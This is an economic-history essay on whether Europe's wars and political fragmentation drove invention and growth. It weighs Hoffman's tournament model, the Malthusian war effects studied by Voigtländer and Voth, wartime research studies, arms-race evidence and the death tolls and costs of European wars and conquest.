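Two rulers can compete for a prize worth P, which might be territory, a trade route, glory or a victory over heretics. A ruler who wants to compete first pays a fixed cost b to set up an army or a navy. He then decides how much to spend on the war. The first ruler spends z1 and the second spends z2. Each unit of spending has a political cost, c1 for the first ruler and c2 for the second, because a king who squeezes his nobles for money may face a revolt. The first ruler wins with probability z1/(z1 + z2), his share of the total spending. If only one ruler pays the fixed cost, he takes the prize without a fight.

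Each ruler keeps spending until one more unit costs him as much as it adds to his expected winnings. When both do this, their total spending Z is

Z = P/(c1 + c2).

The ruler with the lower political cost spends more and is more likely to win. Suppose that this is the first ruler. The second then wins with probability c1/(c1 + c2), and after subtracting his costs he can expect to gain P × [c1/(c1 + c2)]² − b. He stays out if this is negative, so a war takes place only if

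P ≥ b(1 + c2/c1)².

Suppose two rulers can fight over a prize of 100, and each faces a political cost of 1 and a fixed cost of 10. Both will compete if the prize is worth at least 40, so they go to war. Each spends 25, which together uses up half the value of the prize, or 70 per cent with the fixed costs included. Each ruler still gains 15 on average, which is enough to make him compete again.

Rulers with unequal political costs fight less. If the second ruler's cost rises to 2, he fights only if the prize is worth at least 90. War still occurs, but total spending drops from 50 to about 33. If his cost rises to 3, the threshold is 160 and he does not fight. One dominant ruler therefore brings peace in this model, and weapons stop improving.

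Now suppose that both rulers get better at raising money, so that the political cost of each unit they spend falls from 1 to ½. Total spending, which their subjects pay for, doubles to 100. Neither ruler is better off, because each still bears a political cost of 25 and still has an even chance of winning.

Hoffman explains progress as learning by doing. Rulers find out what works by using it, so the more they spend, the more chances they have to find a better gun or drill. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 units of spending pay for one trial, and that any improvement between 0 and 10 per cent is equally likely. Spending 50 units pays for five trials, the best of which averages an improvement of 8.3 per cent. Doubling the spending raises this only to 9.1 per cent. Returns within a single war therefore diminish quickly, and progress continues because the losers copy the best design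 and everyone starts the next war from there.

In this model the same spending produces both the cost and the gain, so a treaty that halved Z would relieve taxpayers but also slow the learning. But Z measures resources, not deaths, so here too the threat of war alone might produce some of the learning. An army that buys and tests guns for a war that never comes will still learn something, though presumably less than it would in battle. Hoffman came close to this view himself in his 2015 book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, which treats the nineteenth century as an armed peace in which weapons kept improving.

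### Weapon prices and the Indian exception

In a review of Hoffman's book, Eloranta (2016) lists four conditions that Hoffman thinks Europe met: wars were frequent, military spending was consistently high, the money went into gunpowder weapons, and little stood in the way of military innovations. The choice of weapon matters because rulers learn only about the weapons they buy, so China learned little about siege guns from its wars with the steppe nomads.

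To show that European weapons improved, Hoffman collected the prices of cannon, handguns and gunpowder in England, France and Germany between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. He compared them with the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. If muskets get cheaper while wages and iron don't, gunsmiths must have found a way to make them with less labour or material. Weapons did get cheaper relative to these costs. The method probably understates the progress, because an eighteenth-century musket was also a better weapon than a sixteenth-century one.

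He also estimated that the effective firepower of a French infantryman grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1600 and 1750, or roughly ninefold overall. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Gifts of Mars* (2013), put average technological progress before the Industrial Revolution at about 0.1 per cent a year, or 16 per cent over the same period. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a soldier can fire faster because he has a more expensive gun, but the gap is still very large for a preindustrial economy.

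Neither set of figures proves that war caused the improvement. Better ironworking would have made cannon cheaper even if ironmasters had developed it to make pots and nails. Hoffman's case depends on comparisons with regions where rulers fought under different conditions, of which eighteenth-century India is the most interesting.

India in the 1700s suggests that war alone was not enough to produce invention. After the Mughal Empire began to break up early in the century, its successor states fought one another, Afghan invaders and European trading companies almost continuously. Indian rulers adopted new weapons quickly and hired European officers to train their infantry, but they contributed few original inventions. The best-known exception was Mysore's iron-cased rockets, which the British copied. Hoffman argues that Indian rulers found it politically difficult to raise money, because local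 lords kept much of the tax, and that a prince who won might soon lose his winnings to his own relatives. In the terms of the model, c was high and P was low, so Z stayed small however often they fought.

This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing with an independent measure of India's political costs. Nobody can observe these costs directly, so there is a risk of inferring that they were high because innovation was low. Eloranta also notes that fiscal data for states outside Europe are sporadic. India's experience does at least rule out the simple claim that frequent war produces original weapons.

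Hoffman goes further and links Europe's military progress to the Industrial Revolution. One good example is the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who patented a method of boring cannon in 1774 and was soon boring accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. But Eloranta finds this part of the argument harder to verify, because military spending can also crowd out civilian work, as when a craftsman spends his life improving muskets instead of looms. The army contributed little to the spinning machines that transformed the British cotton industry.

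### Exit, copying and failed censorship

Other scholars think that rivalry among Europe's states encouraged invention in ways that didn't require war. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that having many states protected Europe against stagnation. An emperor's mistake affected his whole empire, and his subjects might never learn what they had missed. If a European king made the same mistake, competition with neighbours who did better could correct it.

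The economic historian Joel Mokyr applies a similar argument to ideas. Koyama summarises Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* as saying that early modern Europe combined political fragmentation with cultural unity. Fragmentation let unorthodox thinkers flee persecution and stopped conservatives from coordinating a ban. Cultural unity gave those thinkers readers across the continent, through the network of scholars who wrote to one another and whom contemporaries called the Republic of Letters. Both were necessary, because a thinker who escaped to a country where nobody could read his work would have survived without spreading his ideas.

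Europe's political division helped Galileo publish even though he couldn't leave. After the Inquisition condemned him in 1633, he spent the rest of his life under house arrest near Florence. The Church forbade him to publish, so he sent his book on mechanics abroad, and a firm in the Dutch city of Leiden, where the Pope had no power, printed it in 1638. The Qing government in China also often persecuted scholars for what they wrote, but they had no neighboring independent Chinese state in which to publish instead.

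Rivalry can also offset the tendency of successful places to shut out newcomers. Mokyr has argued that a city's guilds and property rights encourage innovation at first but hold it back later, when established manufacturers use them to keep out competitors. A single city is therefore likely to innovate only for a while. Europe had many cities, so when one became less innovative another could take over, and together they produced a great deal of innovation.

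Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) combines these arguments and adds that power was also divided within states, where kings, nobles, the Church and towns each held some of what a Roman emperor would have held alone. Scheidel expects that a surviving empire like Rome's would have behaved like Byzantium, which regulated the economy, managed the Church and never adopted communes, guilds, public debt or parliaments.

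Scheidel's best illustration is ocean exploration. The Ming dynasty sent out huge fleets in the early fifteenth century, at enormous expense and for no material benefit. When opinion at court changed, the voyages stopped, and nobody else in China was in a position to continue them. Columbus, on the other hand, took his plan to Portugal, which turned him down, and then to Spain, which eventually said yes. He needed only one of several governments to agree with him. (The Portuguese experts were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, so having several governments to ask also helps people with bad arguments.)

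All this work is weak on measurement. Koyama finds Scheidel fairly persuasive, but he points out that nobody can yet say how much fragmentation mattered, or for which developments it was critical rather than one influence among many. Most of the argument also rests on comparing Europe with China, which differed in so many ways that the comparison can't single out one cause.

Other periods offer a little more evidence. The city-states of classical Greece seem to have grown for several centuries. Italy was similarly divided, and Britain's income per head didn't exceed that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. But Song China and the medieval Middle East also had long spells of prosperity based on trade and towns. So large empires could grow rich too, although none went on to sustained growth through innovation.

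A defender of the view that war drove invention could fairly point out that the wealth of the Greek and Italian city-states eventually attracted predatory neighbours, and that the city-states couldn't afford to keep up with the cost of defence. A state has to survive to serve as a refuge. When the Leiden printers published Galileo's book, the Dutch Republic had been fighting Spain for its independence, with one long truce, since the 1560s.

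This is a good objection to the view that refuges need no military defense, but it doesn't show that war produced the ideas. The Dutch needed an army because Spain might conquer them. If conquest had been impossible, the printers could have kept printing without one. The objection therefore supports the common-cause reading, in which the refuges and the wars both arose because no authority stood above the states.

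### War, disease and wages

The damage war did may also have made Europeans richer. Voigtländer and Voth begin with the model of Thomas Malthus, in which the supply of land is fixed and population grows whenever wages rise. Suppose 100 families share 1,000 acres, ten each. If plague kills 20 families, the other 80 have 12.5 acres each and live better. They then have more surviving children, and after a few generations there are again 100 families with ten acres each. Only a lasting rise in the death rate or fall in the birth rate will keep the number at 80.

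Better technology doesn't raise incomes for long in this model. At the usual preindustrial rate of 0.1 per cent a year, output grows by about a tenth in a century, whereas a population can easily grow by 3 per cent a year. A better plough therefore leads to a larger population rather than a richer one. This makes it puzzling that European incomes never fell back to their level before the Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century.

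Voigtländer and Voth argue that war kept the death rate up. The survivors of the Black Death were richer, so their rulers could tax them more and spent most of the money on war. Armies then carried plague, typhus and smallpox into isolated valleys where people had no resistance. The deaths left more land for each survivor, which kept incomes and taxes high enough to pay for the next war. Fighting did much less harm to the land itself, and farmers could rebuild wooden houses and breed new livestock within a few years.

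Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, compared European countries between 1300 and 1700. The share of people living in towns, which they use as a sign of prosperity, rose by 7.4 percentage points in countries with above-average numbers of wars and by 2.8 points in the rest. Income per head grew almost twice as fast in the warlike countries between 1500 and 1700. They also fitted a full version of their model to the data, and it can account for Europe's higher incomes and larger towns in 1700 without any technological change.

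This last result shows that the mechanism could have been large enough, but not that it was responsible. The comparison between countries is also fairly weak evidence. It covers only about 20 countries, and rich ones can afford more wars, so some of the correlation must come from wealth leading to war. Voigtländer and Voth's own account depends on rich rulers fighting more. They reply that better technology or institutions can't have made the warlike countries rich in the first place, because population growth would have cancelled out the gains.

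That reply depends on the Malthusian model. Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that several statistical studies find Malthusian forces relatively weak in Europe before 1800, but they are more impressed by a study that found strong forces in England by using the weather to isolate the effect of good harvests. If the forces were weak, technology and institutions are again possible explanations of Europe's early lead.

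Even if the theory is entirely right, people were better off because others had died, not because anyone had learned to produce more from an acre. Western Europeans also got the same result peacefully by keeping births down: they married late, often in their mid-twenties, and many women never married. The gain from having fewer people has largely disappeared in rich countries, where land is now a negligible part of the capital stock.

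### Behind the city walls

War may have encouraged invention more directly by driving people into towns. Soldiers on the march stole crops, burned farms and forced villagers to house them, while a walled town could keep out a much larger force. Walls were also cheaper per person in a big town, because a town with four times the area needs only about twice the length of wall. In *From Warfare to Wealth*, Dincecco and Onorato call such towns safe harbours and argue that people who fled there went on to gain political freedoms, education and skills. In earlier work on nearly 700 European cities between 800 and 1800, they found that exposure to conflict was associated with city populations 6 to 11 per cent larger on average per century.

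In *The Economic Legacy of Warfare*, Cassidy, Dincecco and Onorato (2015) looked for effects of war that last to the present. They located more than 600 land battles and other land conflicts between 1500 and 1799 and scored each European region by how close it was to them. They then compared regions within the same country, allowing for geography and early population. Regions that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference, had 17 to 20 per cent higher income per head in 2005. Of the several explanations they tested, the one that stood out was that people in the war-torn regions had accumulated more education and skills.

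Armies may simply have fought where towns were already rich, so Cassidy and colleagues also looked at cases where a child inherited a throne. A country with a ruler under 16 was a tempting target, so regions near its borders saw more fighting for reasons unrelated to their prosperity. The results were similar. They could be misleading if child rulers affected growth in some other way, for example because a weak regent had to give the border towns more freedom. The team checked that the results would hold if such effects were moderate.

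A bigger limitation is that the study compares regions with one another. If a war drives weavers from the countryside of one region into a town in another, the first region loses and the second gains, and the comparison counts the difference as a benefit of war. It can't show whether Europe as a whole got richer. Cassidy and colleagues also cite Voigtländer and Voth's urbanisation figures as support for the safe-harbour theory, but Voigtländer and Voth explain them by disease and land, and one correlation can't confirm both accounts. In those figures, Switzerland had few wars and slow urban growth, yet it later became one of the richest countries in the world.

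In *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011), Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong suggest that war encouraged invention indirectly, by pushing European manufacturing into towns. Unlike farmers, who couldn't move their land, manufacturers could move their tools away from soldiers who might steal them. In China, where wars within the empire were rarer, more manufacturing stayed in the countryside. Food cost more in towns, so wages there had to be higher, which made machines more attractive.

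Suppose making a day's cloth takes either ten workers, or five workers and a machine that costs 6 a day. In a village where the daily wage is 1, ten workers cost 10 and the machine method costs 11, so nobody buys the machine. In a town where the wage is 1.5, ten workers cost 15 and the machine method costs 13.5, so the manufacturer buys the machine and has a reason to look for a better one.

In this example the price of cloth also rises, from 10 to 13.5, and stays higher until someone greatly improves the machine. Rosenthal and Wong accept that war burdened the European economy for a long time and that the benefit was accidental. They compare China and Europe with the help of a simple cost model, so they produce no estimate comparable to the 17 to 20 per cent above. It is also hard to say how much of the move to towns was due to war, since manufacturers had other reasons to go there, such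 as credit and customers.

### Conquest as a selection process

Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* (2023) objects that explanations based on land per head and city walls can't be complete, because they imply that more war is always good. War also killed people who would have made discoveries. William Gascoigne, who invented the telescopic sight, died at the battle of Marston Moor in 1644, aged 32. The essay proposes that competition between states did good mainly by replacing bad governments with better ones.

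Eric Weese and a colleague combined more than 10,000 maps of Europe's borders with the populations of 2,206 cities. Four in five of the cities changed hands at least once between 1000 and 1850. These cities lost almost 30 per cent of their population relative to cities that didn't change hands, and usually took about a century to recover. After allowing for this temporary loss, the researchers found that a change of state was associated with a permanent population gain of about 20 per cent. Before the change, these cities had been growing as fast as the others, which makes the comparison more credible.

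Part of the gain came from effective states taking over more cities. In the 1690s, for example, merchants on the Rhine paid customs duties about every six miles, and the French abolished the tolls when they occupied the region a century later. Cities also did better under states that cared about them, and some benefited simply because a change of government broke up old patronage networks. But the gains shrank with each further change of government. Conquerors took Ghent so often that it didn't return to its medieval peak until the nineteenth century.

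These results are stronger evidence for competition between governments than for war, because the changes of state include inheritances, treaties and revolutions as well as conquests. Works in Progress adds that European states gained enormously from copying one another without conquering anyone. Parliaments spread from Castile to much of western Europe, although rulers copied them partly because they helped to raise money for war. The study also measures city populations rather than invention. A city can grow by attracting people from its neighbours, and a bigger city isn't necessarily more inventive.

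### Military research in the twentieth century

The best evidence on whether military work leads to civilian inventions comes from much later. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid firms and universities to work on radar, proximity fuses, the mass production of penicillin and other projects. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used patents to trace what happened to the places that got this money. They compared clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, by the share of the cluster's wartime patents that the agency had funded.

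After the war, the heavily funded clusters pulled ahead of the others in patenting, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the agency had closed. These clusters also had more new high-technology firms and more jobs in those industries. American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields the agency had supported. Gross and Sampat think the wartime money gave the clusters a critical mass of people and firms, which then attracted more.

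Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied a quieter period in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019. They examined industries across the rich countries of the OECD, and firms in France, to see whether government research money replaced private money or attracted more of it. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, which would bias the answer. The economists therefore relied on changes in defence research, because defence budgets depend more on events such as the end of the Cold War than on the prospects of an industry such as chemicals.

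They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led firms to raise their own research spending by roughly 5 per cent. Productivity also grew faster, and firms in the same industry abroad did more research. This is evidence against the fear that military research crowds out private research. It doesn't settle Eloranta's worry about earlier centuries, when most military money went on soldiers, ships and fortresses and hardly any on research.

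These two studies show that military research can have large civilian benefits. Neither compares it with civilian research of the same size, so they don't show that it works better. It would be surprising if it worked better, since some of its results are secret and many are useful only to an army. The countries Moretti and colleagues studied were also at peace for most of those years, so the benefits came from research budgets and didn't depend on combat.

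The American space programme suggests that rivalry can lead governments to pay for a great deal of research without a war, but perhaps not without an enemy. NASA took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget in 1966, during the race to the moon. Congress was so generous because it feared the Soviet Union, and the United States has never spent that kind of money to compete with a friendly country. NASA's share of the budget fell sharply once the race was won.

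### Which gains needed war?

The view that war drove invention is strongest for weapons. European guns improved for centuries while rulers spent heavily on them, and it's hard to see why they would have spent so much without expecting to fight. But most of that improvement was valuable only because other people had guns too. If every army's muskets become twice as good, no country is safer, and civilians gain only from spillovers into things like steam engines.

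War also seems to have contributed to high wages and the growth of towns, which gives the engine reading some further support. But these gains depended on conditions that no longer hold in rich countries, such as scarce farmland and walls that could stop an army. Late marriage and trade could produce some of the same results without any deaths. A country that wanted more machines today would do better to subsidise them than to rely on the effects of wartime plunder.

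The free movement of people and ideas fits the by-product reading much better. Galileo's printers, Columbus's second application and the spread of parliaments all required several independent governments, and in none of these cases was the useful step a battle. These gains are probably the more important ones, because modern growth depends on a continuing supply of new ideas and not on land per head. They also have the weakest quantitative evidence, because historians have no list of the books that a European emperor would have suppressed.

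The timing of European invention also gives the by-product reading some support. By Tilly's figures, which Voigtländer and Voth reprint, great powers were at war in 95 per cent of years in the sixteenth century, 78 per cent in the eighteenth and only 40 per cent in the nineteenth. Invention sped up over the same period and was fastest in the nineteenth century. This doesn't rule out war or the threat of it as a cause, because earlier wars may have had delayed effects and the great powers of the nineteenth century kept large armies and feared one another. But it is difficult to argue that Europe needed constant fighting to remain inventive.

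## What did Europe's wars and arms races cost?

Two common estimates of how often Europe's great powers fought seem to contradict each other. In Tilly's figures, a great-power war was under way in 95 per cent of years in the sixteenth century and 78 per cent in the eighteenth. Hoffman's 2012 article finds that the average major power was at war 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600, but 29 per cent between 1750 and 1800.

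Both can be right, because Tilly counts a year if any great power was fighting, while Hoffman follows each power separately and takes the average. Suppose five powers each spend 29 per cent of their time at war, and their wars have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all five are at peace at a given moment is 0.71 to the fifth power, or 18 per cent, so somebody is fighting 82 per cent of the time. Real wars involve at least two sides and often overlap, so this is only an illustration, but it comes close to Tilly's 78 per cent. Hoffman's figures are the better guide to how much of his life a typical Frenchman or Austrian spent in a country at war. (Tilly's table also lists 17 wars in the eighteenth century with an average length of one year, which can't fill 78 years, so it's best to ignore the lengths.)

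Neither set of figures measures the size of the wars. According to Gennaioli and Voth, England's armed forces tripled between 1550 and 1780, France's grew about fivefold, and Austria's grew from 9,000 men to 253,000. A year of war in 1780 could therefore cost far more than one in 1550.

### Who died, and of what

Historians have to estimate early death tolls from parish registers, tax lists and army returns, so the ranges are wide.

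| War | Deaths | Share of population | Main causes of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | 4.5 to 8 million | 15 to 40% of Germany's | Plague and hunger |
| Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | 2.4 to 6 million | 1 to 3% of Europe's | Disease |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 to 22 million | 3 to 4% of Europe's | Battle for soldiers; hunger, disease and massacre for civilians |
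| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 60 to 75 million | About 3% of the world's | Killing of civilians, battle, hunger and disease |

Wilson's *The Thirty Years War* (2010) puts the war's dead at about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians. He thinks the Holy Roman Empire lost at least a fifth of its people, a much larger share than in either world war. In 1940, the German historian Günther Franz estimated that the countryside lost about 40 per cent of its people and the towns 33 per cent. Critics replied that Franz's sources recorded households instead of people, that he may have relied on the worst-hit places, and that taxpayers had a reason to make their villages look empty.

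Many English-speaking historians then settled on a loss of 15 or 20 per cent. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, complains that nobody produced new data to support this lower figure. Parish registers, which had nothing to do with taxes, show deaths on roughly the scale that Franz described. Outram argues convincingly that the 15 per cent figure is weak, but Wilson's minimum and Franz's estimate still differ by several million people.

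Outram concludes that battle explains no more than about 5 per cent of Germany's losses. He cites an estimate that 200,000 soldiers on all sides died in battle and twice as many died of disease. Wilson's total for dead soldiers is three times as high, so the 5 per cent figure could be too low, but most of the dead were civilians on either count.

Outram sampled a quarter of the places in an 1890 catalogue of German epidemics and famines to find out what killed the civilians. Plague was the cause given in 64 per cent of the 348 reports of mass death during the war, hunger in 12 per cent and military action in 3 per cent. These are percentages of reports rather than of deaths, and the catalogue's compiler was mainly interested in epidemics. Still, soldiers seem to have killed far more civilians by eating their food and spreading disease than by attacking them.

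Eyewitness accounts are a poor guide to death tolls. William Crowne, an Englishman who travelled through Germany in 1636, reported that plague had killed 22,000 people in seven weeks during the siege of Hanau. The old town normally had no more than 3,000 inhabitants. Refugees and soldiers had added to that number, but a local history puts the deaths at a third of the population.

The numbers for the Napoleonic era are better but still rough. GWonline's *French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* gives 2.5 million military and one million civilian casualties for 1792–1815, without saying whether casualties include the wounded. Duducu, in *7 things you (probably) didn’t know about the Napoleonic Wars*, quotes the historian Michael Rapport's estimate of five million deaths for 1803–1815 alone. Rapport thinks this was as large a share of Europe's population as died in the First World War. Hurl-Eamon,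 in *Introduction*, agrees about the scale but notes that these deaths were spread over a much longer period.

Disease again caused most of the deaths. The Napoleon Series' *British Casualties, Peninsular War (1808-1814)* lists about 35,600 British army deaths in Spain and Portugal, two-thirds of them from disease. Combat caused a smaller share of deaths at sea. *Napoleonic Wars casualties*, an online compilation, reports that only 7 per cent of the Royal Navy's dead between 1804 and 1815 died in action, while twice as many died in shipwrecks, fires and other accidents.

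Napoleon took 500,000 to 600,000 men into Russia in 1812 and lost nearly all of them. One calculation in *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* attributes about 41,000 deaths to combat and 200,000 to infections, including typhus and dysentery. Barbieri (2025) used DNA to identify two of the other diseases involved, paratyphoid fever and a relapsing fever carried by lice.

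Battle rather than disease killed most of the soldiers who died in the First World War, because artillery had become so destructive and medicine had improved. Disease still killed many people where medicine failed. In Serbia, typhus killed about 200,000 people out of a prewar population of around three million. In the Second World War, civilian deaths far outnumbered military ones. The war killed 3 per cent of the world's population, but about a seventh of the Soviet Union's and a sixth of Poland's.

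Comparisons between Europe and other regions are less reliable than comparisons within Europe. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) relies on a catalogue of conflicts since 1400 that is incomplete for the distant past and outside Europe. Europe may therefore look more violent relative to other regions than it was, because more of its records survive.

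### What the money bought

Hoffman estimates that the major powers of early modern Europe spent 40 to 80 per cent of their budgets directly on their armies and navies. Including subsidies to allies and payments on old war debts raises France's share during the Thirty Years' War to 95 per cent. This broader measure better reflects what war cost in a given year, since French money sent to Sweden paid for soldiers too. But a total for several wars should include either the money a king borrowed or the money he repaid, because including both counts the same expense twice.

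Budget shares can also mislead because early governments did little besides fight. A king who spends 80 per cent of a tiny budget on war may cost his subjects less than one who spends 40 per cent of a large budget. English taxes per person, measured in days' wages, rose tenfold between 1500 and 1780. If the military took 80 per cent in both years, its cost per person rose from about one day's wages to twelve. For a family of five, that comes to two months of a labourer's pay, though poor families paid less than this because richer people paid some of their share.

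Much of the money went into things with no civilian use. Fortresses cost so much that Louis XIV supposedly asked whether the one at Besançon was made of gold. The new fortresses also made wars longer, because an army that won a battle still had to take one strongpoint after another. In the eighteenth century, even one of the English navy's smaller ships cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies.

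Some of what rulers lost in war went to other rulers, so it was not a cost to Europe as a whole. Frederick the Great extracted 55 to 82 million thalers from Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania during the Seven Years' War, enough to pay for between a third and a half of it. Adding this sum to Prussia's military spending would count the same money twice. Gennaioli and Voth calculate that 42 peace settlements between 1500 and 1780 also redistributed territory equal to 14 per cent of the earth's land surface, much of it overseas. These transfers destroyed nothing, but rulers spent lives and resources competing for them.

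### Why rivals arm even when neither wants war

States can end up paying for weapons that leave nobody safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. They can't be sure what its new army is for, so they build up their own, which gives the first state more to worry about.

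Suppose a government values a world where neither side arms at 4, and one where both arm at 2, because both then pay for weapons without gaining an advantage. If it alone arms, it gets 3. If only its rival arms, it gets 0. This government likes mutual restraint best, but it can't be sure its rival will hold back. If it puts the probability of that at p, restraint is worth 4p on average, while arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two such governments that each put p at 60 per cent will both arm, and each will see the other's weapons as proof that it was right to worry.

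Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when defensive weapons looked the same as offensive ones. In the example, good fortifications might raise the value of being the only side without new weapons from 0 to 1. The government will then hold back as long as p is above one-half. If forts can't be used to attack anyone, building them also frightens the neighbours less.

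The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is the standard example. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made older ones, including dozens of Britain's own, much less useful. Britain had only a small lead in this new type of ship, so Germany could now compete, and in 1908 it decided to start building four large ships a year. Many people in Britain suspected, largely wrongly, that Germany was secretly building even faster. The British government had been debating whether to order four ships or six in 1909, and eventually ordered eight.

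Between 1900 and 1914, Britain's annual naval budget rose from about £29 million to £47 million, and Germany's tripled from about £7 million to £22 million, according to A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954). When war broke out, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers in service, and Germany had 17. Despite its spending, Germany was still too weak to challenge the British fleet directly, while Britain had paid much more to keep a lead it already had. Some of Britain's increase would have happened without Germany, because ships were getting more expensive and Britain had other rivals.

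Jervis's theory explains the British side of this race better than the German side. Britain imported most of its wheat, so it saw control of the sea as a matter of survival. A navy that could protect British trade could also cut off Germany's, and no German admiral could count on Britain using it only for defence. But Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the German programme, wanted more than safety. He hoped a fleet strong enough to do Britain serious damage would force it to make political concessions, so a treaty that removed all fear of attack would not have satisfied him.

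### Did arms races make war more likely?

Even if the ships had no effect on the chance of war, the money spent on them was wasted, though the amount was fairly small. Niall Ferguson estimates in *The Pity of War* (1998) that armies and navies together took about 3 per cent of Britain's national product in 1913 and 4 per cent of Germany's. An arms race that makes a great war even slightly more likely does much more harm. A rise of one percentage point in the chance of a war that kills 15 million people would mean 150,000 more expected deaths.

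It's hard to show that the naval race had this effect. It had eased by 1912, when Germany began putting more of its money into its army, and the crisis of July 1914 started over Serbia. The race did help push Britain closer to France and Russia, which made Britain more likely to join a war on the continent. The build-up on land probably mattered more for the war's timing, because Russia was expanding its army and some German generals wanted to fight before the expansion was finished.

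Statistical studies have tested whether arms races tend to lead to war. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes between states that were racing each other, and in only 3 of the other 71. Wallace's counting method casts doubt on this large difference, because he counted each world war many times, once for each pair of countries involved. In 1983 Paul Diehl corrected for this and used a different measure of arms races. He found that only a quarter of the disputes after a mutual build-up ended in war, and that ten of the thirteen wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

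Most later studies reached conclusions between these two. Susan Sample found in 1997 that, before nuclear weapons existed, build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate. Wallace and Diehl had looked only at states already in a dispute, which left out arms races that prevented disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison therefore first identified arms races among long-standing rivals, then checked what followed. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), they reported that rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars.

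Governments may arm because they already expect a war, in which case the weapons may predict the war without causing it. Arms races probably did raise the risk of war in Europe somewhat, given how the fear of falling behind affected German thinking in 1914. But the evidence doesn't support Wallace's figure or any other precise estimate.

### The people Europeans conquered

European rivalry also harmed people in other parts of the world. Scheidel's (2017) review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* summarises how Europeans turned skill at war into control of territory. Heavily armed private companies and adventurers did much of the conquering, while merchants elsewhere often faced tighter government control or bans on foreign trade. Europeans claimed about half of the planet by 1800 and controlled four-fifths of the land outside Antarctica by the First World War.

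Hoffman counts the slave trade among the consequences of this military lead. European and American ships took about 12.5 million captives from Africa across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the voyage. Others died during capture, on the march to the coast or on the plantations, but nobody has good figures for those deaths. The voyage deaths alone, spread over three and a half centuries, were somewhat below the lowest estimate of deaths in the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars.

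European weapons mattered less in Africa than in the Americas. African rulers and merchants sold most of the captives, and tropical disease kept European armies out of the interior until the nineteenth century. Europeans needed weapons to seize and hold the American colonies where enslaved people worked, and to fight other Europeans for those colonies.

A united Europe might not have enslaved fewer people. A European emperor who wanted sugar could have organised the trade himself. But he could also have banned it everywhere at once, whereas an independent kingdom could stop only its own ships. Political fragmentation therefore protected slave traders from a ban, as it protected Galileo's printers. Britain banned its subjects from the trade in 1807, but about a quarter of all the captives crossed the Atlantic after that, mostly to Brazil and Cuba.

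The largest loss of life in the Americas came from Old World diseases such as smallpox, to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Conquest and forced labour made the epidemics worse, but ships from a united Europe would have carried the same germs. These deaths were mostly due to contact between the continents, and blaming them all on Europe's rivalries would greatly exaggerate the harm done by fragmentation.

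### Would a united Europe have had these deaths anyway?

Deaths inside Europe are also hard to attribute to war. Plague struck central Europe about once a decade before 1618, so some of the people who died during the Thirty Years' War would have died in peacetime too. Outram estimates how many using simulations of a population hit at random by epidemics and bad harvests. Over fifty years, the population shrank by 37 per cent in the worst case and grew by 3 per cent in the best. He takes the midpoint, a loss of 17 per cent, as a rough guide to what Germany might have lost without the war.

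The estimate of deaths due to the war depends heavily on Germany's total population loss. Germany had perhaps 15 million people in 1618. If it lost 40 per cent of them, or 6 million, subtracting the 17 per cent of the 1618 population that might have been lost anyway leaves about 3.5 million deaths. If it lost only 20 per cent, the same subtraction leaves fewer than half a million. But the 17 per cent midpoint is almost certainly too high, since Germany's population had grown by about a third during the sixteenth century despite repeated plagues. If the population would merely have held steady in peacetime, the war caused the whole loss.

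Bad weather doesn't explain the famines either. *Climate, peace, and conflict* describes how exceptional cold and failed harvests made the war worse without directly starting it. Outram finds that reports of hunger rose before the great harvest failure of 1635 and continued after good harvests returned. In 1634 the harvest was sufficient only where "troops and mice" had spared it.

Religion and rebellion are harder to discount as causes of the Thirty Years' War. History Revealed's *Europe's apocalypse* describes the war as a struggle for constitutional and religious power within the Holy Roman Empire. It began in 1618 when Protestant nobles in Bohemia revolted against their Habsburg ruler, and an emperor ruling all of Europe could easily have faced a similar revolt. Independent states then expanded the war. Outram dates the worst of the suffering to the years after Sweden invaded in 1630.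 Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight and joined the war on its side in 1635, because it feared the Habsburgs more than it disliked heresy. Europe's division into independent states therefore probably contributed more to the war's length and scale than to its outbreak.

The French wars of 1792–1815 also grew out of a revolt against a government. Some of the killing was plainly civil war, as in the Vendée, where republican troops put down a royalist rising and well over 100,000 people died. Most of the later deaths came from fighting between states, but Napoleon was trying to control those states himself, and around 1810 he had nearly done so in western Europe. An emperor who already ruled the continent would not have needed to fight those wars, but someone would first have had to conquer it, and Napoleon's attempt was among the most destructive conflicts on the list.

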